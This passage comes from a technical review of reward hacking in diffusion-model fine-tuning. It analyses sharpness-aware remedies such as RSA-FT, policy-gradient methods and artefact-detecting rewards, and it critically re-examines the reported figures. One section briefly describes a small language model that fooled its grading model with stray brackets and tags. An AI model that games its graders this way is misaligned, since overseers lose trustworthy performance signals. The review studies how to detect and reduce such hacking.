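Pictures alone could not show whether noise search exploits invisible detail. Kim and Sim instead measured how quickly the reward model's score changes around the images a generator produces during tuning. They suppose that hacking exploits steep places, where the score changes quickly. If so, steepness should rise as the images get worse, and a tuning method that avoids steep places should do less harm.

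### Reward sharpness and its one-step estimate

Reward sharpness, S₁, is the average drop in score under the worst small change to an image:

S₁ = E[ r(x) − min r(x + δ) ], with the minimum over ‖δ‖ < ρ

The average runs over images x, and ρ limits the Euclidean length of the change. Finding the exact minimum would take a separate search for each image, so Kim and Sim take a single step of length ρ down the reward gradient:

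S₁ ≈ E[ r(x) − r(x − ρu) ], where u = ∇r(x) / ‖∇r(x)‖

This estimate cannot exceed the true drop, because it tests only one of the allowed changes. For small ρ it is close to ρ‖∇r(x)‖, so S₁ mostly measures slope. The name is a little misleading, since "sharp" usually suggests a narrow peak, and at the top of a narrow peak the slope is zero and the formula gives no direction to step in.

Kim and Sim note that the estimate can use several steps, but that the one-step version correlates best with how well the reward generalises. Choosing a measure for its correlation tends to make the correlation look stronger than it is. One-step estimates can also mislead. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reports that classifiers trained against attacks of one or two steps developed a jagged loss surface and had 0% accuracy under a stronger attack. A frozen reward model cannot become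 jagged during tuning, but a single step may still miss the worst direction.

### What a correlation along a training run can show

Kim and Sim tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-K and tracked S₁ alongside two held-out rewards, PickScore and ImageReward. S₁ had a Pearson correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, so a straight-line fit on S₁ would account for 64% of the variation in PickScore and 45% in ImageReward. The correlation was weaker with ImageReward, the more independent check of the two.

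The correlation has the sign that the adversarial explanation predicts. If sharpness had stayed level or fallen while the held-out scores dropped, that would have cast serious doubt on the explanation.

But any two quantities that drift steadily during tuning will correlate, so even the number of training rounds would correlate with PickScore. Suppose the generator gradually oversaturates its colours, which lowers PickScore, and HPSv2 happens to be steeper for vivid pictures. The correlation between steepness and PickScore could then be just as strong even if the tuning had exploited no steep direction. Neighbouring checkpoints are also nearly the same generator, so twenty of them carry much less information than twenty separate runs.

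A better test would compare images from one checkpoint that have about the same HPSv2 score, to see whether PickScores are lower where the reward is steeper. Another would correlate the changes in steepness and PickScore between checkpoints instead of their levels. Kim and Sim do not report either test.

### Why a steep score is likely to be wrong

An argument from work on language models helps here. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suppose that the true preference r* changes by at most L per unit of distance between two outputs. Two outputs a distance d apart then differ in r* by at most Ld. If the reward model puts them further apart than that, by more than some K > Ld, it must be wrong about the pair. Ackermann and colleagues prove that its pairwise loss then exceeds that of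 r* by at least

2(σ(K) − σ(Ld))² · P

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and P is the probability that the generator produces such a pair. With K = 1, Ld = 0.1 and P = 10%, the bound is about 0.0085. Guessing at random gives a loss of 0.69, so the theorem shows that steepness implies some error, but not that it accounts for much of it.

The assumption about r* suits images better than text. People judge two nearly identical pictures similarly, but changing one digit in a correct written answer can make it wrong.

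Ackermann and colleagues also had a cleaner way to measure the error. They used one large reward model as r*, both to label the training comparisons and to judge the results. They then trained a language model to write summaries in cycles, resetting the reference point of the KL penalty at the start of each. In each cycle the size of the gradient jumped and then fell, and the reward model's error and the sharpness fell with it. A common drift could explain a single trend more easily than these repeated falls. Unlike S₁, however, their sharpness is the largest drop among 32 random changes to the language model's weights.

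Penalising the size of the gradient also helped. In one experiment, a small language model learned school mathematics from grades given by a second language model, which it could fool with stray brackets and tags. The small model's true accuracy was 20.7% without a penalty, 24.2% with a KL penalty and 41.0% with the gradient penalty.

A score can also be wrong where its slope is small, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that a gradient penalty could then even cause hacking. Measuring sharpness can't reveal hacking when the slope is the same everywhere. For example, the redness formula that Eyring and colleagues tuned on has the same gradient for every image, so S₁ is the same for a normal photograph as for a solid block of red.

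### Flattening the reward

Kim and Sim's remedy, Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning (RSA-FT), replaces the score of an image with the worst score nearby:

r̃(x) = min r(x + δ), over ‖δ‖ < ρ

Let g be the reward gradient, as before. To first order, the worst change is a full step against it, δ = −ρu, which lowers the score by ρ‖g‖, so

r̃(x) ≈ r(x) − ρ‖g‖

Tuning on the flattened reward is therefore roughly the same as tuning on the original reward with a penalty on steepness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived the same first-order relation for classifiers, showing that training on slightly attacked images amounts to penalising the gradient.

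Following r̃ uphill requires the gradient of the penalty, which involves H, the matrix of second derivatives of the score:

∇r̃(x) ≈ g − ρHu

H would have more than 600 billion entries for a 512-pixel image, but nobody has to compute it. The gradient at the shifted image already contains the product:

∇r(x − ρu) ≈ g − ρHu

So the method only has to shift the image a distance ρ down the reward gradient, score the shifted image, and pass the gradient of that score back to the weights. Treating the shift as a constant drops a term of order ρ², which does not affect the approximation.

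In one dimension, the shifted point lies lower on the slope than the original point. The gradient there is smaller where the score gets steeper on the way up, so the update shrinks, and larger where the score levels off towards a peak, so the update grows. The one-step method therefore slows the approach to a narrow peak at its foot but speeds it up near the top. This only partly fits Kim and Sim's description, in which flattening removes isolated peaks that people would not prefer.

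### The matching shift in the weights

RSA-FT also shifts the generator's weights, an idea from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, developed for ordinary training. SAM looks for weights w whose neighbours all have a low training loss L:

minimise over w: max L(w + ε), with the maximum over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

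Each round of SAM takes a step of length ρ in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. SAM cut one network's error on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, from 2.2% to 1.6% with the best training recipe Foret and colleagues tried on that network.

Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022) showed in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning* that SAM is a special case of penalizing the length of the gradient. The general method mixes the gradients at the original and shifted weights, whereas SAM uses only the gradient at the shifted weights. They also warn against a very small step, because it makes the two gradients almost identical.

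Reward tuning maximises a score, so Kim and Sim step the other way. With J as before for the derivatives of the pixel values with respect to the weights, the shift is

ε = −ρ_w Jᵀg / ‖Jᵀg‖

The complete method regenerates the image with the weights θ + ε, adds the image shift δ, and updates θ using the gradient of the result's score.

Kim and Sim connect the two shifts by citing a duality between SAM and adversarial training. A layer that computes z = Wx gives a different z if either x or W changes, so a network that tolerates changes to W may also tolerate changes to x. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) found some support for this in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*. SAM raised a classifier's accuracy under attack from 3.4% to 25.4% without lowering its accuracy on clean images, while adversarial training raised it to 57.5% but considerably lowered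 clean accuracy.

The duality applies only loosely to reward tuning. Zhang and colleagues trained the same network they attacked. In reward tuning, the attacked network is the reward model, which stays frozen, while SAM acts on the generator. Shifting the generator's weights by ε changes the picture by about Jε, so it tests the score on other pictures the generator can draw. The image shift δ is not limited to such pictures and may contain grain that the decoder could never produce.

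### A linear reward leaves nothing to flatten

Suppose now that the reward is exactly linear, r(x) = w·x. Its gradient is w at every image, including the shifted one. The flattened reward is

r̃(x) = w·x − ρ‖w‖

which is the original minus a constant. The image shift then has no effect on the tuning, whatever the size of ρ. S₁ is also the same for every image, so it could not correlate with anything. The image shift can work only through curvature, meaning changes in the gradient from one point to the next.

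This is a problem for the linearity hypothesis, because flattening does not protect against the kind of exploit the hypothesis describes. If the image shift reduces hacking, the reward must curve noticeably within a distance ρ of the image. A reward that is nearly linear within that distance, but whose slope changes between very different images, could still produce the correlation with S₁. In that case, the shift would change each update very little.

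Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, dispute the linearity hypothesis more directly. They argue that near-linear behaviour around an image makes a classifier more robust, not less. Suppose that an attacker must raise the classifier's loss by c, that the loss has slope ‖g‖, and that its largest curvature is ν. With a quadratic approximation to the loss, the attacker needs a change of length at least

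(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, this value is close to 1 when the curvature ν is near zero, but 0.5 when ν = 4. For the same slope, curvature can reduce the size of the perturbation an attack needs.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 support this. An ordinary network had 38.0% accuracy under a one-step sign attack and 0.2% under a twenty-step attack within the same limit. After further training on adversarial images, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%, so one linear step was almost as effective as twenty steps. In a separate test with larger changes to the images, penalising curvature alone raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training.

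The two views are easier to reconcile than they look. Moving a distance ρ up the gradient changes a score by about

ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ²·uᵀHu

Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic explains why the first term can be large even when nobody can see the change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that the second term can further reduce robustness. A robust reward model therefore needs both a gentle slope and low curvature, but the image shift in RSA-FT can reduce the slope only where there is some curvature. It is unsettled which term matters more in practice, though Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the first-order term dominated in their experiments. All these results concern a classifier's loss, which takes the logarithm of a probability and so is curved even if the network's raw outputs are linear.

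The weight shift doesn't have this limitation. The second derivatives of the score with respect to the weights are

JᵀHJ + Σᵢ gᵢ∇²xᵢ

where xᵢ is one pixel value and ∇²xᵢ contains its second derivatives with respect to the weights. The first term is zero for a linear reward. The second remains, because the picture depends on the weights in a curved way. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) argues that the corresponding term in ordinary training is critical to whether gradient penalties help. A gain from the weight shift alone is therefore no evidence that the reward is curved. A gain from the image shift alone would be.

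### Scores with and without flattening

Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to four direct fine-tuning methods: DRaFT-LV, AlignProp, ReFL and DRTune. DRTune computes gradients at only a tenth of the sampling steps and, like ReFL, scores an estimate of the finished image. The table gives their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the test prompts of HPD, the dataset used to train HPSv2. HPSv2.1 is the reward used in tuning, and each cell shows the score without RSA-FT, then with it.

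| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore (held out) | ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.903 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 |

Kim and Sim's main table lists the last figure for DRTune as 1.452, but their text and ablation table both give 0.903. The higher number is almost certainly a misprint, because it would be a huge gain next to a PickScore gain of 0.01. The ablation table also lists ReFL at 0.932 instead of 0.903.

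AlignProp improved by far the most. Under PickScore's pairwise formula, AlignProp's lead of 1.32 corresponds to a 79% chance that a person prefers the new picture, while DRTune's lead of 0.01 corresponds to 50.2%. AlignProp also improved on DrawBench, a separate set of prompts, where its HPSv2.1 score rose from 25.12 to 29.59 and its PickScore from 20.98 to 21.51.

There was less reward hacking to fix than the argument suggests. Of the methods in the table, only AlignProp without flattening lowered a held-out score below the original generator's, and it still raised ImageReward. ReFL without flattening beat flattened AlignProp on all three rewards.

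The ablation switches the two shifts on separately. Each cell gives HPSv2.1 and then PickScore.

| Method | Neither | Image shift only | Weight shift only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 / 20.67 | 27.30 / 20.82 | 27.83 / 20.78 | 28.28 / 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 / 20.35 | 30.98 / 21.22 | 31.56 / 21.43 | 32.02 / 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 / 21.96 | 35.67 / 22.01 | 35.77 / 22.01 | 35.81 / 22.13 |
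| DRTune | 34.93 / 21.91 | 35.09 / 21.83 | 34.81 / 21.83 | 35.57 / 21.92 |

AlignProp's starting scores differ slightly from those in the main table. Either shift alone gave AlignProp most of its improvement, so the two seem to have much the same effect on it. With DRTune, each shift lowered PickScore when used alone, and the weight shift also lowered HPSv2.1, although Kim and Sim say that each shift improves every metric.

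Taken at face value, the image-only column is evidence that HPSv2 is curved, because an exactly linear reward would have produced no change. The change is large for AlignProp.

The gains on newer and larger generators were mostly smaller. These are the held-out PickScores:

| Generator | Original | ReFL | DRTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 22.56 | 22.66 → 23.08 | 22.78 → 22.94 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 22.40 | 22.37 → 22.41 | 22.33 → 22.41 |
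| FLUX.1-dev | 22.51 | 22.57 → 22.64 | 22.59 → 22.67 |

On Stable Diffusion 3, ordinary tuning lowered PickScore slightly, and RSA-FT only brought it back to about where it started. HPSv2.1 rose by 0.21 with ReFL and 0.55 with DRTune. The paper lists gains of 1.45 and 1.38 beside these scores, but those numbers are from the SDXL table. On FLUX.1-dev, RSA-FT raised HPSv2.1 by 0.16 with ReFL and 0.26 with DRTune.

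Kim and Sim also used FID to measure how far the tuned generators' pictures had moved from the original generator's. RSA-FT reduced this distance from 76.36 to 48.70 with ReFL but increased it from 88.82 to 92.92 with DRTune. The ReFL result supports their account fairly well, since the generator scored higher while staying closer to its starting point. KID, a related measure, changed in the same directions but gave the opposite order for how far plain ReFL and plain DRTune had drifted.

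Most of this evidence comes from reward models, which may share flaws with HPSv2. In the one human study, 17 raters compared pictures from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 with and without RSA-FT. Depending on the generator and tuning method, they preferred the RSA-FT version in 57% to 65% of comparisons for visual quality and 57% to 68% for fit to the text. These margins are larger than one would expect from the small PickScore gains on Stable Diffusion 3. Kim and Sim say the study is too small for firm conclusions. It also left out AlignProp, where the reported gain was largest.

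### Less hacking or better optimisation

RSA-FT raised HPSv2.1 in every comparison of the full method, even though this is the score that hacking is supposed to inflate. If the plain methods had gained their scores from steep, meaningless patterns, removing those patterns should have lowered the scores. Kim and Sim can answer that generators stop improving in steep regions, and that a generator that avoids them finds better pictures, which score higher on every measure. That is possible, but it would make the remedy hard to distinguish from a better optimiser.

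Without flattening, AlignProp raised HPSv2.1 by only 1.36 points, while ReFL raised it by 11.38 on the same generator. AlignProp had previously optimised HPSv2 successfully, so this run probably went wrong, perhaps because the gradient through many sampling steps became unstable. A run that barely raises its own reward is a poor example of reward hacking, and anything that stabilised the training could have improved all three scores.

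RSA-FT also takes more computation per round, since the shifted weights require a second image and a second backward pass. When Foret and colleagues tested SAM, they compensated for the extra computation by allowing ordinary training twice as many passes through the data. Kim and Sim kept each method's usual number of rounds. Matching computing time would make the comparison fairer, and it would be more informative to compare held-out scores at the same HPSv2.1 score.

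### The size of the image shift

Kim and Sim tried ρ = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and chose 0.01. This is the length of the whole change, which spreads over every colour value in the picture. For a 512-pixel image, the typical change to each value is

0.01 / √786,432 ≈ 0.000011

On a scale from 0 to 1, that is about 1/350 of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit file, or about 1/700 for a 1,024-pixel image.

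Adversarial training uses much larger changes. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained the highly robust classifiers in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* with changes of length 3. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out, the length must grow with the square root of the number of values to keep the change per value the same. If the classifiers took 224-pixel images, the equivalent length at 512 pixels is about 6.9, almost 700 times Kim and Sim's ρ.

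The penalty ρ‖g‖ may also be tiny when the shift is this small. In the earlier example of a linear score on a 224-pixel image, the weight vector has length 0.388, so the penalty is about 0.004. Under the pairwise formula, a score difference of 0.004 gives a predicted preference of 50.1%.

The shift could still matter if the reward curved very strongly. Curvature that changed the slope along u by 10% over a distance of 0.01 would, if constant, change it by 100% over a distance of 0.1, which for a 512-pixel image is only about 1/35 of a brightness step per value. Such a reward would be far from linear over the distances at which adversarial attacks usually work. Clark and colleagues tried to reuse one reward gradient for slightly altered copies of an image and failed, which hints at strong curvature, but their copies differed by far more than this. Kim and Sim do not report how much the gradient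 changes over the shift, which would be simple to measure.

Kim and Sim's search over ρ, with DRTune on Stable Diffusion 3, is inconclusive. The image shift alone gave HPSv2.1 scores of 31.20, 31.50 and 31.29 for ρ = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while plain DRTune scored 31.31. The chosen value, 0.01, gained 0.19 over plain DRTune, and the other two scored slightly below plain DRTune. Each score is a single figure without error bars, so differences between training runs could be as large as the gain. Kim and Sim also picked the best ρ on the same test prompts they used for the final results.

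The weight shift is a more plausible source of improvement. Its length is also 0.01, not far below the 0.05 that Foret and colleagues suggest as a default for SAM. The same weights act at every sampling step, so a small change to them can alter a picture noticeably. In the corresponding search on Stable Diffusion 3, what appears to be the weight shift alone reached 32.01 on HPSv2.1 and 22.48 on PickScore, higher than the complete method's 31.86 and 22.41.

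A control with random shifts of the same length would help separate the possible causes. If a random image shift did as well as the worst-case one, the benefit could not come from avoiding the steepest direction. Rounding may also matter, because developers often train in 16-bit arithmetic to save memory, and at that precision a change of 0.000011 to a mid-grey pixel is rounded away.

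## Reinforcement learning that never sees the reward's gradient

Policy-gradient fine-tuning uses only the scores of finished images, yet generators tuned this way also hack their rewards. Either scores alone are enough to find adversarial images, or much of this hacking has another cause.

### From scores to weight changes

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), which treats each denoising step as a random decision. The network computes an average next array, μ_θ, and the sampler adds fresh noise ε_t, scaled by s_t:

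x_{t−1} = μ_θ(x_t, c, t) + s_t ε_t

One round of training goes as follows:

1. Generate 256 pictures in 50 steps each, and keep every intermediate array.
2. Score the finished pictures.
3. Turn each score into an advantage A by subtracting the average score for that prompt and dividing by the standard deviation.
4. Change the weights so that the steps behind above-average pictures become more probable and the steps behind below-average ones less probable.

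The update follows

E[ A · Σₜ ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

Each step is Gaussian, so the derivative of log p with respect to μ_θ is ε_t/s_t. The update therefore moves the network's prediction towards the noise that preceded a good picture and away from the noise that preceded a bad one. It needs no derivative of the reward model or of the chain of sampling steps.

Flow models normally add no noise while sampling, so they have no random decisions to reinforce. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, replaced the usual sampler with one that adds noise at every step but in theory leaves the distribution of pictures unchanged. Flow-GRPO computes each advantage within a group of pictures made from the same prompt. Its training pictures take 10 steps instead of the 40 used afterwards, which makes training more than four times faster. It can also subtract a KL penalty, which is easy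 to compute because both generators' steps are Gaussians with the same variance:

KL = ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² / (2s_t²)

With GenEval's object checks as the reward, Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95.

### How well scores reveal a direction

A simple calculation suggests that scores are a poor guide to fine patterns. Suppose that the sampler adds n independent random numbers ε to an array and that the score responds linearly, with gradient g. From N pictures, the policy-gradient estimate of g is

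ĝ = (1/N) Σᵢ (g·εᵢ) εᵢ

The estimate ĝ is right on average, but its cosine similarity to g is about 1/√(1 + n/N). With n = 16,384 numbers in a Stable Diffusion 1.4 latent and DDPO's N = 256 pictures, the similarity is about 0.12. A small step along ĝ would therefore raise the score about 12% as much as an equally long step along g.

Pictures also differ in content, which usually affects the score far more than fine noise does. If the noise accounts for a share f of the variance in scores, the similarity is about 1/√(1 + n/(fN)). With f = 1%, it drops to 0.012. DDPO scored about 50,000 pictures in four hours, and pooling that many would raise the similarity only to 0.17, even if the same pattern worked on every picture. Coarse features are much easier to learn. If 256 coarse values, such as the colours of large patches, explain nearly all the variance, one batch gives a similarity of 0.71.

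Policy-gradient tuning should therefore find hacks that people can see, such as garish colours or missing backgrounds, long before it finds faint grain. This argument needs testing, and there are reasons to doubt it. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes attacks that find adversarial examples from a classifier's outputs alone, by estimating the gradient from many queries. However, those attacks query small variations on one image, whereas reward tuning mostly scores pictures with different content. The calculation also treats all n directions as equally available, but the generator's weights can produce only some of them, which would make the search easier.

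### The same rewards with and without the gradient

*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* compares its policy-gradient method with DRaFT. The two reached similar scores on ImageReward, the reward they were trained on, but DRaFT had a lower held-out aesthetic score and produced some noisy pictures. The policy-gradient generator also had the higher aesthetic score on PartiPrompts, a separate set of over 1,600 prompts (5.477 against 5.279). These results fit the prediction, but the policy-gradient method also kept some of the original training loss, which may have prevented the noise.

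McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) ran a closer comparison in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*. Their method generates two pictures from the same starting noise, with slightly different noise added along the way. It then shifts every sampling step towards Δr·Δx, the difference between the pictures' scores multiplied by the difference between the pictures themselves. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore plus a vision-language model's judgement of prompt fit, and tested it on OneIG-Bench, a held-out measure of prompt fit.

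| Source of the update | Best held-out prompt fit |
|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 79.56 |
| Paired score differences | 84.25 |
| True reward gradient in place of Δr·Δx | 83.73 |
| True reward gradient, passed back through the sampling steps | 68.78 |

The third row is only half a point lower than the second, which suggests that access to the exact gradient is not enough to cause severe hacking. Passing the gradient back through the sampling steps did far more harm, so how a method uses the gradient seems to matter more than whether it has one. However, a measure of prompt fit could miss fine grain in the images.

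McAllister's group also argue that only a small fraction of each Flow-GRPO update increases the reward, as the calculation above would suggest, and that the rest pushes the generator in random directions. In a long run without a KL penalty, Flow-GRPO's images developed grid-like patterns. Strong horizontal stripes appeared for almost all prompts at epoch 830 and were gone five epochs later.

The stripes recurred across prompts, as the parallel with universal perturbations predicts. But a pattern that raised the score should persist, and the stripes came and went. McAllister and colleagues infer that the reward weakly penalises them, so they look more like drift than an exploit. Their own method never produced stripes, but its pictures became steadily more saturated after about 200 epochs, a coarse, visible change of the kind that should show up easily in the scores.

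Some of the noise comes from the sampler, so noise in a training picture doesn't prove that the generator has learned to add it. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, showed that Flow-GRPO's sampler adds more noise than it removes. By their formula, ten equal steps at a noise setting of 0.7, the setting that worked best in Flow-GRPO's own tests, would leave noise of about 0.08 in the finished latent, on a scale where the starting noise is 1. The reward model then scores visibly noisy pictures and often ranks them wrongly. In McAllister's tests, changing only the sampler raised Flow-GRPO's held-out prompt fit from 79.56 to 82.94.

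### DDPO's two failures

The earliest policy-gradient hacks in this literature come from DDPO, in which Black and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make images with large JPEG file sizes. The generator first added noise and sharp edges, and its images eventually lost all recognisable content. As in Clark and colleagues' JPEG experiment, the noise is not an adversarial example, because it really does increase file size. The result does show that a policy gradient can teach a generator to produce fine grain. But file size depends on the amount of grain and hardly at all on its arrangement, so the search did not have to coordinate thousands of values, as an adversarial pattern would require.

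The other failure involved prompts that asked for a number of animals. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each picture, and the reward was the similarity between the description and the prompt. The generator learned to write the requested number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack, in which writing inside an image misleads a vision model about what the image shows.

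The turtle pictures are adversarial examples in a broad sense, because the writing changed the network's answer but not the number of turtles a person would count. Unlike the perturbation in the panda image, the letters are easy to see, as is the cat texture on the mouse. The pictures can also be explained without the linearity hypothesis. Training the reward model to resist small perturbations or blurring the picture slightly before scoring it would probably not help.

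Both failures are visible, as predicted, but Black and colleagues found them by looking at pictures, which would not reveal a faint pattern. They also made one check with a held-out reward, the aesthetic score. When they tuned on ImageReward with four prompts, the aesthetic score for one prompt, "four wolves in the park", began to fall within 25,000 scored pictures. They considered the effect mild.

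### Accurate scores for bad pictures

Many newer experiments use rewards that check one specific thing, such as whether the text in a picture is correct. Liu and colleagues tuned on GenEval with and without a KL penalty, and both runs scored 0.95. Without the penalty, DeQA, a learned measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77, and ImageReward fell from 0.87 to 0.44. With the penalty, DeQA was 4.01 and ImageReward rose to 1.03. They conclude that a KL penalty does more than early stopping would.

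Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) disagree. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, they found that a KL penalty mainly slows training, and that runs with and without it show similar hacking once they reach similar rewards. They support this by describing the generated images, so the measurements in *Flow-GRPO* are stronger evidence. However, the two groups used different algorithms and may have used different penalty strengths.

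In Liang's experiments, a generator tuned only on GenEval drew the requested objects but often left out the background. GenEval scores these pictures correctly, because they contain the prompt's objects in the right number and colours. But it doesn't measure backgrounds, so tuning on it does nothing to preserve them.

### Artefacts under every reward

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, compared four rewards on Janus-Pro, which generates a picture as a sequence of discrete tokens instead of by denoising. The rewards were HPS, a preference score; Grounding DINO, an object detector; ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt; and HPS combined with Grounding DINO. Most runs lasted about 3,000 steps, but the HPS run's scores began to collapse after about 1,200.

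Each reward raised closely related scores but lowered others. Training on HPS lowered both measures of prompt fit and produced oversaturated colours. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with lower preference and quality scores. No reward consistently raised UnifiedReward, a held-out score that covers both quality and prompt fit.

Under all four rewards, the pictures also had structural faults such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. In the paper's test on 202 pairs of clean and faulty pictures, Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs and ORM did so in 149, so fixing a fault would usually not raise the reward for a generator tuned on either model.

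Their remedy, ArtifactReward, is an unmodified vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a carefully chosen instruction. Starting from a one-line question about artefacts, an automatic procedure collected the model's mistakes on about 200 labelled pictures, rewrote the instruction to address them, and kept the versions that worked best. The reward is the probability of "no" relative to "yes":

r = p(no) / (p(no) + p(yes))

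ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 80% of pairs, with ties counted as half. The other models ranged from 39% for MANIQA to 68% for ImageReward.

The researchers then added ArtifactReward to each of the original rewards and tuned the generator again. The table shows realism scores on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o judges the pictures, for the versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion weights.

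| Reward | 1B, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

ArtifactReward improved realism in every case. With HPS on the smaller generator, the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, probably because the colours became less vivid. Even without ArtifactReward, every reward made the smaller generator's pictures more realistic than the original's. Only HPS and Grounding DINO, each used alone on the larger generator, lowered realism. For most of the runs, these figures fit the simple explanation that the original generator already produced such artefacts and the rewards did little to discourage them. The paper instead treats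 the artefacts as loopholes that the generator learned to exploit.

Combining several rewards in an ensemble helped only partly. On the small generator, HPS alone gave a realism of 0.45, HPS with Grounding DINO gave 0.48, and the T2I-R1 recipe, which also includes ORM and a question-answering model, gave 0.49. HPS with ArtifactReward gave 0.58 with only two rewards. An ensemble's success depends on whether at least one of its rewards detects the fault. Liang and colleagues similarly restored missing backgrounds by adding HPS to GenEval, but hacking returned with enough training.

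An ensemble should also weaken an adversarial pattern, much as averaging over shifted copies of a picture does. If two rewards had equally long but unrelated gradients, a small attack would still keep 71% of its gain. Partial success with an ensemble is therefore not evidence for either explanation. A generator might also learn to fool ArtifactReward itself. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) addresses this problem by continuing to train the reward against the generator.

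### Penalising only the doubtful pictures

*GARDO*, from December 2025, starts from a drawback of the ordinary KL penalty, which applies to every picture whether or not its score is trustworthy. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the probability of a picture is

p*(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

With β = 0.04, a picture that the reward overrates by 0.1 becomes e^2.5, or about 12, times as likely as it should be. A larger β reduces this error but also limits how much training favors pictures whose high scores are accurate.

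The method therefore penalises only the roughly 10% of pictures whose scores look most doubtful. It measures doubt by comparing the reward r with two other models, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor:

U(x) = w(r, x) − ½[w(r₁, x) + w(r₂, x)]

Here w is the share of the other pictures in the batch that x beats on a given score. A picture that beats 95% of the batch on the reward but only 20% and 30% on the two extra scores has U = 0.70. The generator is never tuned on the extra scores. In the paper's comparison, adding them to the reward slowed learning considerably.

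Two further changes keep training from stalling and the pictures from becoming alike. The first makes the current generator the new reference for the KL penalty whenever the generator has moved far enough, or after a set number of steps, so the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original. The second multiplies each positive advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the same group of 24, measured with features from the vision network DINOv3. It leaves negative advantages unchanged so that bad pictures aren't rewarded for being unusual.

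These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps on GenEval:

| Tuning | GenEval | PickScore (held out) | HPSv3 (held out) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| No KL penalty, advantages not divided by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty on every picture, advantages not divided | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
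| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned the task as well as the run without a penalty and avoided most of the damage, though both held-out scores ended slightly below the original generator's. When the reward was for correct text instead, accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.92, PickScore stayed level and HPSv3 rose from 9.70 to 9.75. GARDO also improved counting beyond the training range. After training on prompts for one to nine objects, the generator drew exactly ten objects 38% of the time with GARDO, compared with 28% without a penalty and 1% for the original.

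The third row of the table tests the adversarial explanation. When all the pictures in a group score almost the same, dividing by the standard deviation turns tiny score differences into large advantages. If meaningless differences of this kind caused most of the hacking, removing the division should have prevented much of it, but the HPSv3 score recovered only from 6.73 to 6.91. The test is weaker than it would be for a preference score, because GenEval's score changes in steps instead of responding to every small change in the pixels.

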